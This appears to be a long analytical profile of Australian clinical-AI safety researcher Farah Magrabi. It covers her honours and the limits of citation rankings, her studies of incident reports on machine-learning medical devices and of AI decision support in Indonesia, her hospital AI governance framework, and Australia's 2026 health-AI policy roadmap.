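The judges wanted research that had changed policy or services, which is a different test from scientific quality. Only the institute's member organisations and state health department employees could enter, so the competition was fairly local. In its announcement, the institute called Magrabi's classification the "de facto international standard" for analysing IT safety incidents. This was generous, given that Palojoki and colleagues found a lack of consensus six years later. Magrabi used the occasion to point out that no health system,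 in Australia or elsewhere, was actively monitoring for IT-related harm.

In the same year, she became a fellow of what is now the Australasian Institute of Digital Health, which later hosted MedInfo, according to the Centre of Research Excellence in Digital Health. In 2019 she became a fellow of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York in England. The programme worked on assurance for robots and other autonomous systems, which means assembling the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough to use. Macquarie lists the fellowship as an honorary award but doesn't say how York selected its fellows.

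Magrabi's two most significant honours from within the profession are her elections to the American College of Medical Informatics in 2020 and the International Academy of Health Sciences Informatics in 2021. The College's existing fellows elected her for sustained contributions to the field. She was the only Australian elected that year, according to Macquarie University's *Fellow of the American College of Medical Informatics* (2020). Coiera had joined the College in 1999 and Westbrook in 2005. The Academy also elects its fellows, and IMIA founded it, so many of the voters would have known her through the association. Peer election is good evidence of standing among specialists, who can judge the work, but it also favours people the voters have met.

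Telstra Health, the health software business of Australia's largest telecommunications company, included Magrabi in its first Brilliant Women in Digital Health awards in 2021. Macquarie University's *Brilliant Women in Digital Health* reports that five judges chose 25 individuals and one team from more than 140 nominations. The awards aimed to celebrate women in the sector and encourage others to join it, and covered mentoring and product development as well as research.

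### What the citation rankings measure

The newspaper *The Australian* named Magrabi the country's research leader in medical informatics in 2018 and 2020. According to Macquarie University's *Australian research field leader* (2020), the title goes to the researcher with the most citations for papers published in the field's 20 top journals in the previous five years.

A high citation count shows that other researchers are using the work, or at least think they need to mention it. They may not agree with it, because papers that criticise a study cite it too. The count also depends on which journals the compilers include, and every co-author of a paper can be credited with the same citations. It doesn't show whether a hospital changed anything as a result of the work.

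Magrabi's best-known contribution, the classification of health IT problems, comes from papers published in 2010 and 2012. Both fell outside the five-year window for the 2020 title and, if the newspaper used the same rule two years earlier, for the 2018 title. The titles therefore reflect her later papers, not the work that hospitals and safety agencies have used most.

Her profile also cites the website Expertscape, which ranks specialists by their published papers and placed her third in Australia for patient safety from 2010 to 2021. That longer period includes the classification papers, but the ranking is based on publications and doesn't measure whether care became safer.

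## Clinical AI: her present post, research and policy positions

Magrabi is Professor of AI and Patient Safety and leads the AI Systems Safety research stream at AIHI. Several of its recent projects concern AI that patients use directly. According to her Macquarie University profile, one project, due to finish in June 2026, evaluated decision support for a telephone helpline and a symptom checker for consumers. Another examined AI-generated care advice for the public. She is also a chief investigator on a study of transparency in medical AI that runs until May 2028.

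Only one of her three main advisory roles in Australia is clearly current. Since 2019 she has co-chaired the working group on safety, quality and ethics of the Australian Alliance for AI in Healthcare (AAAiH), a body of over 100 organisations that Coiera founded in 2018. In June 2024 she joined a technical reference group on software and AI at the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the national regulator of medicines and medical devices. Her term has probably ended, because her profile lists an end date of 1 July 2026, though the biography there still describes her as serving. She also advised the Australian Digital Health Agency, probably from 2023 to 2025 as the biography states, although a less specific list on the same page gives no end date.

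### The study of machine-learning devices

Magrabi's second position is that the safety of clinical AI depends on how people use and oversee a tool as well as on its algorithm. Her evidence starts with incident reports, which she had also used to study health IT. In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang, Coiera and Magrabi (2023) went back to the FDA's MAUDE database for reports about approved devices that use machine learning, software that learns patterns from data. They analysed 266 safety events from 2015 to October 2021. They used an existing framework for health IT problems to determine whether each problem lay in the device or in its use, and what had contributed to it.

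Most of the events (66%) were hazards that could have led to harm, while 16% involved actual harm, 9% affected the delivery of care and 4% were near misses. Device problems made up 93% of events and use problems 7%, but use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm (relative risk 4.2, 95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). The most common contributor, in 82% of events, was a problem with the data going into the device.

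One group of reports came from people who had bought a device to record an ECG at home. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes how these devices indicated a "normal sinus rhythm" while their owners were having heart attacks. The devices could not detect heart attacks, and their makers had not intended them to. Some people delayed seeking care because of the result. The algorithm may have judged the rhythm correctly in every case, so a more accurate one would not have helped, but a clearer warning on the screen might have.

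Magrabi and her co-authors concluded that safety problems with these devices "involve more than algorithms" and called for a whole-of-system approach "with a special focus on how users interact with devices". HealthExec's *‘Maude’ analysis uncovers problematic AI patterns* (2023) quotes both phrases and lead author David Lyell's remark to the *Sydney Morning Herald* that "AI isn't the answer; it's part of a system". In a later interview with SBS News, summarised in Macquarie University's *AI revolutionises healthcare, but safety is key*, Magrabi stressed that AI tools need rigorous evaluation to show that they improve care without unintended risks.

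The study supports her position on use better than her position on oversight. Bad input data, which originates outside the algorithm, was by far the most common problem. But the finding about harm rests on only about 19 events (7% of 266). The reports also describe what happened with a device but seldom how well a hospital had supervised it, so they can't show that better oversight would have prevented the harm.

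This database also makes it hard to separate problems with a device from problems with how it was used. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) gives the example of a home blood glucose monitor with 275 reported adverse events. The database labels 231 as malfunctions, but many of the reports attribute the event to the user, including one who had used expired test strips. Magrabi's team reduced this problem by coding the events themselves instead of relying on such labels, but they still depended on what the person filing the report had chosen to write.

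### Heart risk assessment in Indonesia

Magrabi was also senior author of *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings* (Susanto, Lyell and colleagues, November 2025), an experiment on whether AI-based advice helps doctors. It ran online in late 2023 with 102 doctors from across Indonesia who were in general practice or training in cardiology.

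Each doctor worked through nine written cases of patients aged 40 to 75 with no history of heart disease. For each case, they estimated the patient's 10-year risk of a heart attack or stroke on a four-level scale and chose the treatment. Three cases came with no decision support, three with the result of a standard American risk calculator with the patient's data already filled in, and three with advice from "AI-based" decision support. Software randomised which cases went with which kind of support. The doctors knew the two tools only as Risk Calculator 1 and Risk Calculator 2, so their views on AI could not easily affect their answers.

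With the AI-based advice, the doctors' rate of correct risk classification was 27 percentage points higher than with no support, equivalent to one extra correct classification for every 3.7 patients. Correct prescribing of statins, which lower cholesterol, rose by 29%, and the doctors took about nine seconds less per case. Aspirin and blood pressure prescribing did not improve significantly, and decisions about referring patients for further tests did not improve at all.

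The tool, however, was a mock-up with no working AI. Its advice came from a general practitioner and three cardiologists on the research team, who had also decided the correct answers to the cases. The study therefore measured whether doctors follow expert advice when a screen presents it as a calculator's output. It could not show whether a working AI would give advice of that quality, or what doctors do when the advice is wrong, which is the danger Magrabi's earlier experiments on prescribing aids had identified. In a survey afterwards, 79% of participants said they would follow the tool's recommendations, which is encouraging for adoption but also a reason to worry about automation bias.

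The mixed results fit her general argument. Doctors received advice on several decisions from the same screen, and the advice improved some decisions but did not change others. In the cases, a referral meant sending the patient to a facility one to three hours away, which doctors may weigh differently from a prescription. Susanto and colleagues called for research in real clinics, and *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (2026), which uses the Indonesian work as its case study, also calls for further evaluation of real-world impact.

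### A governance framework for hospitals

AI governance means the rules, committees and checks by which a health service approves, introduces and monitors AI tools. Magrabi leads a project to give Australian hospitals a workable system of governance. Its first stage, with Alfred Health in Melbourne, ran from October 2023 to March 2025, and a second, with Northern Sydney Local Health District, was due to end in November 2026. *Developing an AI Governance Framework for Safe and Responsible AI* (Freeman, Wang and colleagues), the project's protocol, has seven authors, four from AIHI and three from Alfred Health. Sam Freeman of AIHI is listed first, Coiera sixth and Magrabi last, the usual place for a senior researcher.

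The team began by reviewing 77 existing AI governance frameworks for hospitals and other acute care, in the preprint *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations*. They looked for four components: guiding principles, methods of assessing a tool, coverage of the stages of its life, and an oversight mechanism such as a committee. Only 10 frameworks (13%) had all four. Oversight was the least common, present in 15. Most of the frameworks explained what good AI should be like but did not establish who in a hospital would check. Nobody had evaluated whether any of the 77 made AI safer.

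The count depends on what reviewers accept as a framework. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a separate review with searches up to March 2026, found only 19 but describes the field similarly.

A second preprint, *From Principles to Practice*, introduces the team's own framework, which combines principles with a review checklist and three models of oversight. The full text, *AI healthcare governance framework*, matches the oversight model to the hospital's digital capacity. A well-equipped hospital sets up a dedicated AI committee, with a group of outside experts to consult and an operations group for daily work. A hospital with fewer resources gives the job to an existing committee. One with very little capacity names a coordinator, who sends each part of a proposal to the department that already handles that kind of question.

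### One tool's path through the checklist

The framework includes a hypothetical case in which a hospital with limited capacity wants to use AI to predict triage in its emergency department. The staff proposing the tool first answer three questions: whether it handles identifiable or sensitive data, whether it runs on the hospital's systems, and whether it needs resources such as IT support. If any answer is yes, the tool goes to review, and for a triage tool all three answers would probably be yes.

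The intake form then records the tool's stage of development, setting, purpose and clinical risk. A tool that informs care but leaves the judgement to a clinician is rated moderate risk, and one that makes high-risk decisions by itself is rated high risk. The hospital uses these answers to choose a basic, targeted or full review.

The checklist follows the tool's life cycle. The project team describes the problem, how other hospitals deal with it and why AI would do better. They then describe the patients in the training data and how these differ from the hospital's own. They also give the tool's accuracy, the score at which it will flag a patient and the reason for that score. A section on daily use covers whether a nurse can overrule the tool, who is liable for the final decision and what staff will do if the system goes down. The team must also explain how they will test whether the tool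 performs worse for some patient groups. Most answers are limited to 250 words.

The coordinator sends the form to clinical governance for safety and workflow, to IT for integration and security, and to the lawyers for liability. Reviewers check that the answers are complete, compare them with the hospital's criteria, flag gaps, recommend next steps and decide whether the tool is acceptable. In this example, they find that nobody has tested the tool for fairness. The coordinator gets outside advice, and the recommendation is either to proceed with safeguards or wait for more testing.

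If the hospital goes ahead, it records the tool, its conditions of approval and its next review date in a register. The suggested schedule is to review a moderate-risk tool at 6 and 12 months and then every two years, and a high-risk tool at 3, 6 and 12 months and then every year. A fall in accuracy, a reported incident, a complaint or a major software update can trigger an earlier review. The plan also covers how to remove the tool.

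The gating questions leave a gap. A doctor who asks a public chatbot about a rare disease on a personal phone, without entering patient details, could answer "no" to all three, yet the chatbot's answer may influence treatment. The Victorian Department of Health's *Standards for the use of AI in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026) covers almost exactly this case. It requires the health service to have approved such use and forbids doctors from acting on a chatbot's output alone.

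### Uptake, and the missing evidence on patients

Alfred Health tried the framework on three real tools, for clinical imaging, infectious disease surveillance and deciding which patients could have hospital care at home. Digital Health CRC's *Governance of AI applications in health service organisations*, a page from the research partnership that co-sponsored the work, reports that these cases validated the framework. They tested whether staff could use the checklist and whether it helped identify risks. The project has not published any measurement of the framework's effect on patient outcomes, and such measurements are also missing for the 77 earlier frameworks.

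This is common in the field. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation* acknowledges that many of the safeguards it lists are theoretical or based on expert opinion. A proper test would be difficult because it would need many hospitals, some with the framework and some without, and enough AI-related harm to measure. A smaller study could at least compare how many faults the two groups caught before and after a tool went live.

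Governments have begun using the framework before such a test. The Victorian Department of Health's *Governance Models for AI Solutions in Victorian Public Health Services* (2026) endorses the checklist for higher-risk AI, as a guide that hospitals can apply in proportion to the risk. According to the Digital Health CRC, the framework is also informing guidance from the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care. In slides from May 2026, the Commission proposed exploring how to build AI governance into hospitals' existing processes, similar to what Magrabi's team recommends for hospitals with limited capacity.

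### The 2026 roadmap

In July 2026 the AAAiH published its third national policy roadmap, after editions in 2021 and 2023. *Don't Walk. Run.* (Coiera, Magrabi and colleagues, 2026) makes 28 recommendations in eight areas, from leadership to research funding. The other three authors are D. Silvera-Tawil, S. Tyagi and A. Chan, and the text doesn't identify who wrote which part. Over 96 organisations answered a survey on priorities in late 2025. The authors then tested draft recommendations in focus groups and interviews with 38 people from 20 peak bodies and government agencies. The organisations that answered the survey did not necessarily endorse the final roadmap.

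The recommendations on clinical governance closely resemble Magrabi's hospital work. They would require any organisation that uses AI for clinical purposes to have robust governance, with access to national tools and guidelines. Outside reviewers should check the quality of that governance, for example when the organisation renews its accreditation. These reviews would give the policy some force, because without them a hospital could fill in a checklist badly and nobody outside would know.

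The five authors want "immediate prioritisation and resourcing" of post-market surveillance, which means watching for harm once a product is in routine use. They describe incident reporting in Australia as fragmented. Each state runs its own system, general practice has no formal one, and manufacturers report separately to the TGA. A fault that appears once in each of four states might look like four unrelated accidents. The authors call for the country to join up these systems and for hospitals to routinely report AI incidents to regulators.

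The authors admit that the 2023 roadmap's aim of a formal national plan by the end of 2025 was not met, and Australia still has no coordinated approach. They also have an interest in some of their proposals, since several would direct research money to health AI, the field in which Coiera and Magrabi work. The proposals may still be right, but the case for them would be stronger coming from people with less to gain.

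### Whether adoption can speed up safely

Coiera, who signed the roadmap's introduction, calls "Don't walk. Run." the new mantra. He argues that large overseas companies are already moving into health care, and that if Australia hesitates, they will decide how its patients use AI. Doctors and patients are already using general-purpose chatbots, so on this view, adoption still goes ahead when approval is slow, but without supervision.

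The same introduction acknowledges that industry growth "far exceeds our current capabilities" to ensure that the technology is safe and effective. That could be a reason to slow down, and some evidence supports doing so. MedTech Dive reports on a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Magrabi signed a 2019 warning that political and commercial pressure could push promising tools into use too early.

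Hospitals can speed up some checks without lowering the standard by sharing privacy assessments, reusing each other's procurement advice and giving low-risk tools a lighter review. But finding out whether a tool helps patients takes months or years, however well a hospital is organised. The roadmap's "beacon" sites would partly address this by introducing AI into routine care with fully funded evaluations. The roadmap also makes hospital governance a condition of using clinical AI. It describes national surveillance as urgent but doesn't make adoption wait for it, so hospitals could start using AI before that surveillance is in place.

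### Hospitals or regulators

Under Australia's current rules, the TGA regulates software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot falls outside its remit even if doctors use it to choose treatments. Most AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, are also outside it unless they suggest diagnoses or treatments. The Victorian Department of Health says that in these cases "far greater responsibility" falls on the health service and its clinicians, who must gather the evidence that a tool works.

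A regulator can't know whether a tool suits one hospital's patients, or whether staff on a particular ward have stopped reading its output critically. If Magrabi is right that much of the risk lies in how tools are used, somebody has to check that use locally.

But hospitals differ greatly in what they can manage, so *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* proposes five levels of governance, from small practices just starting with AI to leading academic centres. Victoria allows small and rural services to share oversight. Neither approach gives hospitals the information that only the manufacturer holds. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had reported no safety assessment for 71.8% of the devices it covered and no bias assessment for 91.3%. A hospital can ask for this information,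 but a small one has little power to make a global company provide it, whereas a regulator can refuse to let the product onto the market.

Magrabi has advised the TGA while building tools for hospitals, and the roadmap assigns work to both. It is vaguest about how to divide the work between agencies. It calls for the TGA, the Commission and the Digital Health Agency to "jointly examine their potential responsibilities" for monitoring AI in use, but does not specify who would act when a tool begins to fail in several hospitals at once.

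### Incident reports and generative AI

Generative AI, which produces new text or images, poses a harder problem for the method on which Magrabi built her career, because people can only report errors they notice. A frozen screen is obvious, but a doctor may not notice that an AI scribe has left an allergy out of a fluent, well-organised note.

Critics already doubt that reports are enough for older kinds of AI. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (2024) examined 429 reports on machine-learning devices. About a quarter were potentially related to the AI, and 34.5% contained too little information to tell. In a paper covering about 950 devices, Cohen (2025) finds the American system insufficient for judging whether they are safe and effective. Wang, Lyell and colleagues built automated text classifiers to find the rare reports about machine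 learning, but these cannot detect events that nobody reported. Reports can still reveal dangers that accuracy tests miss, as they did with the home ECG devices.

Coiera, Magrabi and their co-authors expect safety to depend more on checks after release for generative AI than for other AI. They write that it "will soon require real-time monitoring", for instance of live patient records and electronic prescriptions. Such a monitor could compare a drafted prescription with the patient's recorded allergies before it reached a pharmacy. It would help less with a summary of a conversation, because the only record of what the patient said may be the one the AI produced. It would also need access to large amounts of private data, and staff would learn to ignore it if it raised too many false alarms. The roadmap leaves these problems and the question of who would pay unresolved. The governance project's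 second aim is to test automated ways of tracking how AI tools perform over time, which may provide some of the first Australian evidence.
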